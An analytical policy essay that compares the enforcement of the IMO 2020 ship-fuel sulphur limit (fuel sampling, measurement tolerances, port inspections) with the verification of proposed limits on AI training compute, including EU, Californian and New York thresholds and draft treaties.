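# The IMO 2020 sulphur limit as a model for verifying limits on AI training compute

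## The sulphur rule, the compute threshold and the case for comparing them

Since 1 January 2020, an international rule known as IMO 2020 has limited the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.50% by mass, down from 3.50%. It is named after the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Governments enforce it by sampling fuel, inspecting ships in port, forbidding ships to carry fuel they may not burn, and measuring exhaust gases at sea. Some AI policy researchers and campaign groups want states to agree to limit the computation used to train a single AI model. States that signed such an agreement would want to know whether the others were complying, and nobody has yet verified a limit of this sort between states. Through the sulphur rule, governments have nearly seven years of practice in checking a worldwide limit on a physical quantity, so it is a candidate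 model.

### Sulphur in ship fuel

Before 2020 most ships ran on heavy fuel oil, the residue left after a refinery distils the lighter products out of crude oil. Sulphur collects in that residue, and engines release it as sulphur oxides, which damage the lungs and heart and cause acid rain. Shipowners used heavy fuel oil because it was cheap, and fuel is by far their greatest cost. ICS's *2020 Global Sulphur Cap*, a briefing from the shipowners' trade association, puts the price of compliant fuel at up to 50% more than that of the residual fuel most ships had used for 40 years, so an operator who cheats saves the difference.

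IMO cites a forecast that the new limit would cut ships' sulphur oxide emissions by 77%, or about 8.5 million tonnes. A study that Finland submitted to IMO in 2016 estimated that keeping the old limit would contribute to more than 570,000 additional premature deaths between 2020 and 2025.

IMO's member states negotiated the sulphur limit as part of Annex VI, the air pollution annex of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. The governments that have joined the annex, rather than IMO, enforce it as flag states and port states. The flag state is the country where a ship is registered, and it issues the ship's air pollution certificate. The port state is the country whose port the ship is visiting, and its inspectors may come aboard. Both governments can therefore enforce the limit on a tanker registered in Panama that calls at Rotterdam. Only ships of 400 gross tonnage and above that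 visit other parties' ports need the certificate, but the sulphur limit applies to ships of every size, on domestic and international voyages.

A stricter limit of 0.10% has applied since 2015 in emission control areas, sea regions where member states have agreed on tighter rules. The original four are the Baltic, the North Sea, the coastal waters of the United States and Canada, and the sea around Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The Mediterranean followed on 1 May 2025, and the Canadian Arctic and the Norwegian Sea will follow on 1 March 2027.

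Most ships comply by burning low-sulphur fuel, often a blend of heavy fuel oil and something cleaner, and a minority use other fuels, such as liquefied natural gas. The main alternative is to install a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur oxides out of the exhaust, so that the ship can lawfully keep burning heavy fuel oil. Flag states may approve scrubbers as an equivalent to compliant fuel, and by mid-July 2020 they had reported 2,359 of them to IMO. Scrubbers complicate inspections because an inspector who finds high-sulphur fuel in the tank must also check how the ship treats its exhaust before concluding that it broke the rule.

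An amendment that took effect on 1 March 2020 extended the sulphur limit from fuel "used" on board to fuel "used or carried for use". This carriage ban exempts ships with scrubbers and does not apply to fuel that a ship transports as cargo. Because of the ban, port inspectors do not have to show what a ship burned in mid-ocean.

### Training compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on its data. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), measures training compute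 in FLOP.

Policy papers write these numbers as powers of ten; 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Developers reach such totals by connecting thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this arithmetic, into a cluster that can work on a single training run. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals limit both the total, in FLOP, and the rate, in FLOP per second. The total is like the fuel a ship has burned on a voyage, and the rate is like the power of its engine.

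The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the standard argument for regulating computing power rather than, say, the finished model's behaviour. The board defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and it notes that present techniques cannot reliably verify the inner workings of advanced models to outsiders. Computing power is easier to regulate. Advanced models require it, observers can find the large buildings that house it, and engineers can count it. Suppliers can also withhold it, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Production is concentrated too, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board is less confident about verification between rivals, where chips and data centres would need protection against tampering and smuggling. Estimates of how soon verification hardware could be ready range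 from two years to never.

The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that rules would ideally ban dangerous AI development directly, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to write such a rule. It therefore uses large training runs as a proxy.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that prohibit

Several laws already contain a compute threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk, which carries extra obligations. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group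 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that scale. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but that it had made no commitment.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53, which became law in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), defines a model trained with more than that as a frontier model. Developers of such models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education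 (RAISE) Act* copies the definition almost word for word but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. At federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

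None of these laws limits the size of the model a developer may train. New York's comes closest, but it only requires a large developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of the regulator's costs in order to develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

Treaty proposals go further, and the most detailed is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is lower than the compute already used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese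 model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four state thresholds. Their prohibitions range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An earlier review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), includes a fifth prohibition, from a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge.

| Proposal | Regulated above (FLOP) | Prohibited above (FLOP) |
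|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

There are intermediate designs. A 2023 proposal by Miotti and Wasil would reserve all training above 10^24 FLOP for one multinational consortium, in effect prohibiting it for everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a threshold above which developers would have to submit to audits and a network of public institutes could halt development if the risk were too high.

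The difference between a trigger and a prohibition matters to a verifier because developers have more reason to hide breaking a prohibition. A developer that crosses a trigger has to file some paperwork and can disclose the fact openly, whereas one that breaks a prohibition gets to keep the model if it hides the breach. Experience with reporting laws is therefore weak evidence of how well a ban would work. The sulphur limit is a prohibition, although ships can also comply by using scrubbers, and its closest equivalents in AI policy are the treaty proposals in the right-hand column of the table.

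At present, even applying the trigger thresholds depends on trusting developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches had an independent technical means of checking that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all the relevant runs. California's legislature seems to have recognised the problem, since SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, that takes into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

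Outsiders know little about how much compute leading AI models take to train, as a dispute in the past week shows. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, warning that it would burden smaller developers. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has favoured a 10^25 threshold since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sacks and McCandlish may be describing different models, so their statements do not strictly contradict each other, but laboratories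 usually keep these figures secret and no regulator can check either claim. If McCandlish is right, a prohibition at 10^27 would not have affected most of this year's Claude models, which took less than a tenth of that compute.

### Earlier uses of the IMO as a model

Writers on AI governance have mentioned the IMO before, mostly in lists. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) cites it as a body that monitors whether countries adopt, and in some cases enforce, international standards. Its other examples include the civil aviation agency ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety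 and Governance* (2026) praises IMO and ICAO for combining common standards, incident investigation and compliance audits, but warns that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

Other precedents have received more attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys a literature that relies on nuclear arms control, and also on ICAO, the UN climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN. The closest environmental comparison is carbon trading. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs, arguing that cloud companies already meter and bill computing much as a regulator measures carbon at the smokestack. He concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay under a threshold.

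All of this work borrows an institutional form or a pricing scheme. There appears to be no published proposal that works out compute equivalents for the sulphur regime's detection methods (fuel samples and exhaust sensors).

### What "tested" requires

A verification method counts as tested if it meets three conditions. Inspectors must have used it at scale on ordinary ships for several years, not only in a pilot project. Someone independent of the inspected operators must have measured the results. And the method itself must have caused the compliance, rather than low fuel prices or another measure introduced at the same time.

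The last claim is by far the hardest to establish. *A Secure Blockchain-Assisted Framework for Real-Time Maritime Environmental Compliance Monitoring* (2025), drawing on a 2021 analysis by Mellqvist and Jacobo, reports that non-compliance in northern Europe fell from between 5% and 13% in 2015 to below 1% in 2020, and attributes the fall to remote measurement of ship exhaust. The measurements were made at an adequate scale and do not depend on anything the shipowner declares. But port inspectors were also sampling fuel throughout those years, the carriage ban took effect in March 2020, and the oil price collapsed that spring, which reduced the gain from cheating. The fall in violations is good evidence that the regime as a whole was working, but weaker evidence for any one part of it.

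A method may also pass on all three counts for fuel but fail for chips because it relies on a property that fuel has and computation lacks. Each method therefore has to be assessed separately. A verifier's work divides into five tasks, which are much the same for a ship and a data centre.

1. Define the limit, in a unit that an inspector can measure and an operator can predict.
2. Check what the operator declares. For a ship this means comparing the fuel documents with the fuel, and for a developer, comparing a reported training run with what the chips did.
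3. Control possession, so that an operator cannot hold the means of a violation outside the verifier's view.
4. Find what nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cap on how much computing power a state may own would need only declarations and this search for hidden clusters. A cap on training needs more, because the same chips serve for training and for inference and the verifier must learn which of the two they are doing.
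5. Make cheating unprofitable, which depends on the chance of getting caught, the size of the penalty and whether any government with jurisdiction is willing to impose it.

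## Choosing a limit that can be measured

The sulphur limit applies to a concentration, the mass of sulphur in a fuel divided by the mass of the fuel. A compute threshold applies to a running total of all the operations used to train one model. A verifier can measure a concentration from one small sample at any time but can't measure a running total from any single observation, which is much of the reason a data centre is harder to check than a ship.

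### One sample or a complete record

If the fuel in a tank is well mixed, an inspector can find the sulphur content of a thousand tonnes from a cupful. The inspector does not need to know how much fuel the ship has burned or where it has been. ISO's *Petroleum products* (2003), the international standard for the usual laboratory test, requires only a layer of fuel at least 3 mm deep in a small cup. The analyst directs X-rays at the fuel, which makes the sulphur emit X-rays at a characteristic energy, and compares the count of these with counts from samples of known sulphur content. The fuel may not be well mixed, however, and CIMAC's *The Interpretation of Marine Fuel Analysis Test Results* (2024), guidance from an engine industry association, cautions that samples from different points in a delivery add some uncertainty.

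An inspector in a data centre can count the chips and, with the right instruments, estimate how fast they are running at that moment. The total compute used to train a model also depends on how long the chips have spent training it.

An inspector cannot work out how much compute a model's training used from the finished model alone. The inspector can count its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but not the data that its developer trained it on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which tell companies how to count compute under the AI Act, give some examples. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens (the fragments into which software splits text). Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained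 it on 36 trillion tokens.

Governments could have written the sulphur rule as a limit on a running total, such as a yearly sulphur allowance for each ship. Inspectors would then have needed a record of every delivery and every tonne of fuel burned, and one missing delivery would have made the total wrong. Verifiers of a limit on training compute have this problem because that limit applies to a running total.

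### Why a ship may test at 0.53%

Even a concentration needs a tolerance, because two laboratories rarely get the same number from the same fuel. Testing bodies measure the disagreement by experiment. They send portions of one carefully prepared fuel to many laboratories, which all test it by the same method, and calculate from the spread how far apart two sound results can be, as Manipuzha (2026), in *Why Precision Data Matters*, explains for the ship insurer West. The resulting figure is the method's reproducibility, R. Two laboratories testing identical fuel will differ by more than R only one time in twenty. For the X-ray test, ISO gives

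R = 0.0812 × (X + 0.15)

where X is the average of the two results, in percent by mass. At 0.50% sulphur, R is 0.0812 × 0.65, or about 0.053 percentage points.

A port inspector compares one result with a fixed limit, rather than two results with each other, so the margin should be smaller than R. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 1.41s. R is the difference exceeded one time in twenty, which is 1.96 times that, or 2.77s. A single test of fuel exactly at the limit comes out more than 1.645s too high one time in twenty. Since 1.645s is 0.59R, an inspector can be 95% confident that fuel is over the limit only if the result exceeds the limit by more than 0.59R.

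| Limit (% sulphur) | R | 0.59R | Limit + 0.59R | Highest passing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0528 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.0203 | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.11 |

IMO's member states wrote this 95% margin into Annex VI in amendments that took effect on 1 April 2022. According to Gard's *Fitting of fuel oil sampling points becomes mandatory* (2022), a notice from another ship insurer, a sample that an inspector takes from a ship's tanks or fuel lines passes at up to 0.53% sulphur. The sample delivered with the fuel must not exceed 0.50%, with no margin.

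The supplier decides how to blend the fuel, so the supplier has to allow for measurement error. If a supplier blends to exactly 0.50% sulphur, half of all tests will come out above the limit, so a careful supplier aims lower. Under the rule that CIMAC recommends, a supplier who wants 95% confidence that the fuel complies should look for a test result no higher than the limit minus 0.59R, or about 0.47%, where R is the reproducibility of the test method. A ship's crew cannot change the blend after delivery, so a result slightly above the limit can still be accepted for the ship.

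The margin depends on the test method, not the fuel. According to CIMAC's tables, a buyer can reject fuel under a 0.50% limit only if it tests above 0.53% with the X-ray method that Annex VI prescribes, above 0.52% with one American method, or above 0.51% with another ISO method. Averaging two tests makes no visible difference. A rule therefore has to specify the test method and even its edition. Annex VI specifies the 2003 edition of the X-ray standard, although ISO has since published a third edition, *Petroleum products* (2025).

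Before the amendments took effect, some port authorities ignored the margin. *New IMO submission calls for clarity on enforcement of 0.50% sulphur limit*, from IBIA, the ship fuel industry's trade association, describes ships that tested their own fuel, found it marginally above 0.50% and told the authorities, who then made them pump it off. Other authorities took their own samples and treated a single result of 0.51% or 0.52% as a violation. IBIA reminded them that IMO had already issued a circular inviting governments to apply the margin early. IBIA and Jamaica asked an IMO sub-committee to confirm that only an official sample could prove a violation and that fuel within the margin could stay on board. Pumping fuel off a ship takes time and money and risks accidents and spills. IBIA's members had an interest in the outcome, but they were right about the statistics.

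Clear violations exceed the limit by much more than the permitted margin. One of the first ships caught under the new limit, at Qingdao in China, was burning fuel with 0.68% sulphur, according to the law firm CMS. Its fuel exceeded the limit by almost six times the margin.

The ships that reported their own results are the more awkward precedent for AI, because a compute verifier would depend on developers' declarations far more than a port inspector depends on a crew's. An operator that loses a tank of fuel after volunteering a borderline result will hesitate to report the next one.

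### Estimating training compute

The European Commission accepts two standard methods of estimating training compute. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. The formula suits large models that use all their parameters on every token. Where a model uses only some of them, P has to be the number in use.

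The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U its utilisation, the average share of that peak it achieves. The Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

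Utilisation is the hardest of the four quantities for an outsider to know. It depends on how well the developer's software keeps the chips supplied with work and on how often something breaks down. The table shows how a moderate change in utilisation affects the example.

| Utilisation | Days for 10,000 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP | Total after 29 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
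| 40% | 29 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 23 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

A verifier who knew the exact number of chips and the dates, but knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, could estimate training compute to within 25% in either direction. The margin for sulphur is 6% of the 0.50% limit and 12% of the 0.10% limit, while the Commission allows a margin of 30% for compute.

These percentages differ in how they were set and what they apply to. Independent laboratories established the sulphur margin by testing the same fuel. The Commission's 30% allows for the difficulty of estimating compute, and it applies to the provider's own assessment of its error. Laboratory errors are about as likely to be high as low, but a developer just over a threshold would have an incentive to estimate its utilisation at 30%, because a lower utilisation figure reduces its estimated compute. Power meters could in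 principle narrow the range of plausible utilisation without relying on the developer's word.

An error of 25% would matter little in choosing a threshold, since the thresholds proposed for a prohibition differ by a factor of a thousand, but it would matter for a developer whose training run is close to the threshold. Developers are in the same position as fuel suppliers under the sulphur rule, because they plan large runs in advance and, according to the AI Act, can tell beforehand whether a model will cross a threshold. A treaty could therefore hold the planned total to a hard limit and allow a tolerance only for measurements that inspectors make afterwards.

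A limit on speed, in FLOP per second, would be easier to check than a limit on total FLOP. Like a sulphur concentration, it can be checked at a single moment, because an inspector who counts the chips can work out their maximum speed. But it only restricts the size of the cluster, so a developer could still do a large training run by taking longer. A thousand H100s running continuously will pass 10^25 FLOP in under ten months.

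### Which operations count

A verifier has to know which operations to count. As a general rule, the European Commission includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from the start of the main training run through the rest of the model's life. This includes later fine-tuning by the same company. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to produce all 100.

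A developer may leave out of its count the compute it spends on evaluating the model, on experiments it runs only to learn from, and on auxiliary models such as those that score answers during training. It may also leave out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. In distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing, usually larger one, it need not count the compute that went into the existing model.

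All of this is reasonable for a reporting law, but it means that no instrument could record the legal total. A chip performs the same kind of arithmetic in an abandoned experiment as in the final run. A verifier who measured all of a cluster's computation would get an upper bound on the regulated quantity, and would have to rely on the developer's account of what the computation was for to narrow it. The sulphur limit applies to fuel regardless of the crew's intentions, although ships with scrubbers are exempt.

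A verifier who estimates operations from chip-time also needs to know the numerical precision used in training. Chips can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations a second at 8 bits. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that moves its training to 8 bits may use up its allowance in half the chip-time. A verifier who assumed 16 bits would then record half the true total, a larger error than any in the table above.

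Further training can also push a model's total training compute over the threshold long after release, so the Commission expects developers to keep monitoring it. By contrast, a sulphur test result for a tank of fuel still holds for that fuel months later.

### How closely each quantity tracks the harm

Sulphur content is a good measure of the harm because chemistry fixes how much sulphur dioxide a fuel can produce. Nearly all the sulphur in fuel leaves the engine as sulphur dioxide, and a kilogram of sulphur makes about two kilograms of the gas. A tonne of fuel at the old 3.50% limit produced about 70 kg, and a tonne at 0.50% produces about 10 kg. A better engine burns less fuel, but no engine design can get more sulphur dioxide out of the same sulphur. The limit is still an incomplete measure because it applies to each tonne of fuel, not to how many tonnes ships burn. The damage also depends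 on who lives downwind, which is one reason limits are stricter near some coasts.

Training compute has no such fixed relation to what a model can do. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because a single number combines the size of the model with the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate that number easily. In the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather exceeds the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models but does not count as one.

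A treaty could deal with this kind of overcounting through exemptions. Models that become dangerous while staying under the threshold are a more serious problem. Developers get more capability from the same compute as they find better algorithms and data. They can use distillation to transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one. They can also let a trained model work for longer on each question, which a training threshold does not count.

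Recent evidence on the pace mostly concerns the price of running models. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise this as six times the pace at which computing itself has become cheaper, so better chips cannot be the main explanation.

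In their best-known example, the cost fell faster than the trend. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. At the trend rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

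Other methods give different rates of price decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for particular benchmarks that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for the quality of the models, and found that prices fell by only about half each year. This differs from Roodman's result partly because Roodman followed the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu followed the market as a whole. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use so many more tokens. His adjusted index is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by two thirds.

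None of these figures measures training compute. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, and a developer can make a model smaller without losing ability by training it on more data, which may leave the training compute unchanged or even raise it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, but training such a model can take far more than one chip. The 13-fold figure therefore probably overstates how fast training requirements fall, though there is little doubt that they are falling. Sam McCandlish's statement about the compute behind this year's Claude models also suggests that they are.

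Even the slower pace would make a fixed threshold less effective within a few years. If the training compute needed for a given capability halved each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over three years. If it fell 13-fold each year, the same drop would take about eleven months. In either case, the project in the earlier example, which needs 10,000 H100s for a month, would then need 1,000 for a month.

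Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a capability that required training compute exactly at the 10^24 ceiling when the treaty was signed would require less than 10^22, and so become unrestricted, after roughly two to seven years. Such a treaty might well slow these efficiency gains, because developers discover and test many of their improvements on large clusters that they could no longer use, but nobody can say by how much.

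As the threshold falls, a verifier has more possible violators to check and smaller clusters to find. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, introduces the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a given method stops working. It concludes that governments could keep tracking new chips and monitoring known facilities as the threshold falls, at greater expense, but that the search for hidden clusters would fail first.

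### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute correlates with capability, and therefore with risk, and that it has practical advantages over the alternatives because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can in principle check it. They recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do about the risks.

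Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, criticized the idea the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, that small models regularly outperform much larger predecessors, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which capabilities appear at which scale. If governments must have thresholds, she would prefer ones that are adjusted as models change and combined with other indicators of risk.

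They disagree less about the facts than about how imprecise a filter can acceptably be. A filter that catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones can still be useful if a regulator follows up, as EU law allows. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes, and the European Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The Commission can also add benchmarks as algorithms improve.

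A treaty that prohibits training above a fixed number of operations relies more heavily on compute as a proxy for danger than Heim and Koessler's claims support. Heim and four co-authors accept in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit does not prove that the limit addresses the danger, which needs a separate analysis. The sulphur limit avoids this problem because fuel that meets it emits correspondingly less sulphur dioxide.

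Tabarrok argues that the spread of cheap capability is less worrying because the leading models are also getting cheaper and better, so anyone using older or open models stays behind. That may hold in an open market, where defenders can use the best models available. The argument is weaker under a prohibition, because the parties to the treaty would have given up the larger models that were supposed to keep them ahead.

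Moving thresholds of the kind Hooker has in mind would not solve the problem for a prohibition either. A threshold that follows the largest models rises as developers build bigger clusters. That suits a law meant to single out the leading companies, and it would address David Sacks's complaint that 10^25 is too low. But a ban meant to keep a particular capability out of reach needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

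The sulphur limit has come down too, but governments lowered it for cleaner air and could take their time. Even the modest amendment on measurement tolerance, which IMO's members adopted in November 2020, took more than 16 months to enter into force. At Roodman's pace, the cost of a given AI capability falls about 30-fold in 16 months. IMO could invite governments to apply the tolerance early because it made compliance easier for shipowners. A lower compute threshold would outlaw training runs that companies had already planned and bought chips for, so governments would find it much harder to agree to apply it early.

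## Sampling fuel and inspecting ships in port

Port inspectors enforce the sulphur limit by reading a ship's fuel documents and, on a minority of ships, testing the fuel itself. Documents are quick to check, but suppliers and crews can get them wrong or falsify them. Fuel is much harder to fake, though testing it takes longer.

### The records and samples for one batch of fuel

When a ship refuels, or bunkers, the supplier gives the crew a bunker delivery note. The note records the ship, the port, the date, and the fuel's quantity, density and sulphur content, and includes the supplier's signed declaration that the fuel complies with Annex VI. The crew must keep the note on board for three years. It can be electronic if it cannot be edited afterwards, according to IBIA's *UI regulations 18.5 and 18.6 of MARPOL Annex VI BDN* (2023), which interprets the rule. Suppliers keep copies too. Kenya's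 notice to the industry, *KENYA IMO2020 FUEL OIL SULPHUR*, requires licensed suppliers to keep theirs for at least three years, so an inspector who doubts the ship's copy can ask for the supplier's.

The delivery note proves only what the supplier declared, so the supplier and crew also fill a sample bottle during bunkering as evidence of what was delivered. The supplier's representative and a ship's officer seal and sign the bottle. The ship keeps the sample until most of the fuel has been used, and for at least 12 months. IMO's *Fuel oil availability and quality* adds that the sample may be stored off the ship if the authorities can readily access it.

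The delivery note and the sealed bottle can't show what the crew did with the fuel afterwards, so an inspector draws an in-use sample from the pipe between the service tank and the engine it feeds. According to IBIA's *All ships required to have sampling points for taking 'in-use' samples*, this had been the most common method in detailed EU inspections for several years before IMO's members made sampling points compulsory.

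Since the carriage ban, inspectors also have a reason to sample fuel that the ship has not begun to use, which is harder than sampling fuel in use. A sample drawn directly from a storage tank represents only the fuel at that level, so the inspector may need samples from several levels. Cargo can block access to the tank, and if the ship doesn't carry suitable equipment, the inspector has to bring in a specialist.

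| Evidence | Who produces it | Who keeps it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker delivery note | Supplier | Ship, for 3 years; supplier keeps a copy | What the supplier declared |
| Sealed delivery sample | Supplier and ship together | Ship, for at least 12 months | What the supplier delivered |
| In-use sample | Inspector | Inspector takes two bottles; ship keeps one for at least 12 months | What the engine is burning now |
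| Tank sample | Inspector | As for the in-use sample | What the ship is carrying for later use |

Inspectors do not need every type of fuel sample from every ship. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Sulphur Inspection Guidance* (2019) states that a crew has practically no way to raise the sulphur content of fuel on board, so fuel that complied on delivery still complies. It concludes that testing the sealed delivery sample may be enough if a ship stays inside an emission control area and carries a single grade of fuel.

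A ship with two grades of fuel on board is harder to judge because the crew may have let them mix. The sulphur content of a mixture is the average of its ingredients' sulphur contents, weighted by their amounts. Suppose a ship enters the North Sea and switches to fuel with 0.08% sulphur, but a tenth of what reaches the engine is still 0.50% fuel left over from the open ocean. The mixture contains 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.12% sulphur, which is over the 0.10% limit even after the margin for measurement error. Both delivery samples would pass, and only a sample from the fuel line would reveal the violation.

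The chain of evidence is weak at its start because suppliers in countries that have not joined Annex VI have no direct duty to provide a delivery note or a sealed sample. IMO observes that shipowners usually write these requirements into their purchase contracts, which leaves enforcement to the buyer.

### An inspection in Belgium

In *The Role of Belgian Airborne Sniffer Measurements in the MARPOL Annex VI* (2023), Van Roy, Merveille and colleagues describe in unusual detail how Belgium inspects ships. Most of them work for the institute that flies Belgium's surveillance aircraft, so they have a stake in showing that aircraft help, but much of their data comes from the port inspectors. Belgium has eight environmental inspectors who check ships' fuel. They work alongside the ordinary port state inspectors but, unlike them, cannot detain a ship.

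Inspectors first have to choose which ships to board. EU countries can record their inspections in a shared database, THETIS-EU, which also holds alerts about particular ships. An alert may come from a crew member's complaint, a laboratory result that arrived after the ship had sailed, or an exhaust measurement at sea. EMSA advises inspectors to start with ships that have alerts, then consider those not inspected in the past 12 months, and then apply their own country's risk criteria. The database does not notify a port that a suspect ship is on its way, so officials have to look ships up themselves.

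On board, the inspector starts with the documents. Every delivery note should have a matching entry in the oil record book, the ship's log of oil operations. A missing note or entry is itself a violation. If the ship switches fuels, the crew must also record when and where they completed the switch and how much low-sulphur fuel was in each tank. The inspector can compare these entries with the navigation records to check whether the ship switched before entering the emission control area.

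The inspector can also check whether the quantities add up. A ship that burns 30 tonnes a day and has spent eight days in the North Sea will have needed about 240 tonnes of 0.10% fuel. If its delivery notes and tank levels account for only 100 tonnes, the crew must have burned something else. To hide that on paper, the crew would have to falsify several records consistently, including some that the supplier also holds.

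Some crews admit to carrying the wrong fuel. A master who could not buy compliant fuel is supposed to report this to the flag state and the next port before arriving. EMSA stresses that reporting does not exempt the ship. The master has to show that the crew tried other suppliers, although the authorities can't expect the ship to leave its planned route or accept an undue delay to find compliant fuel.

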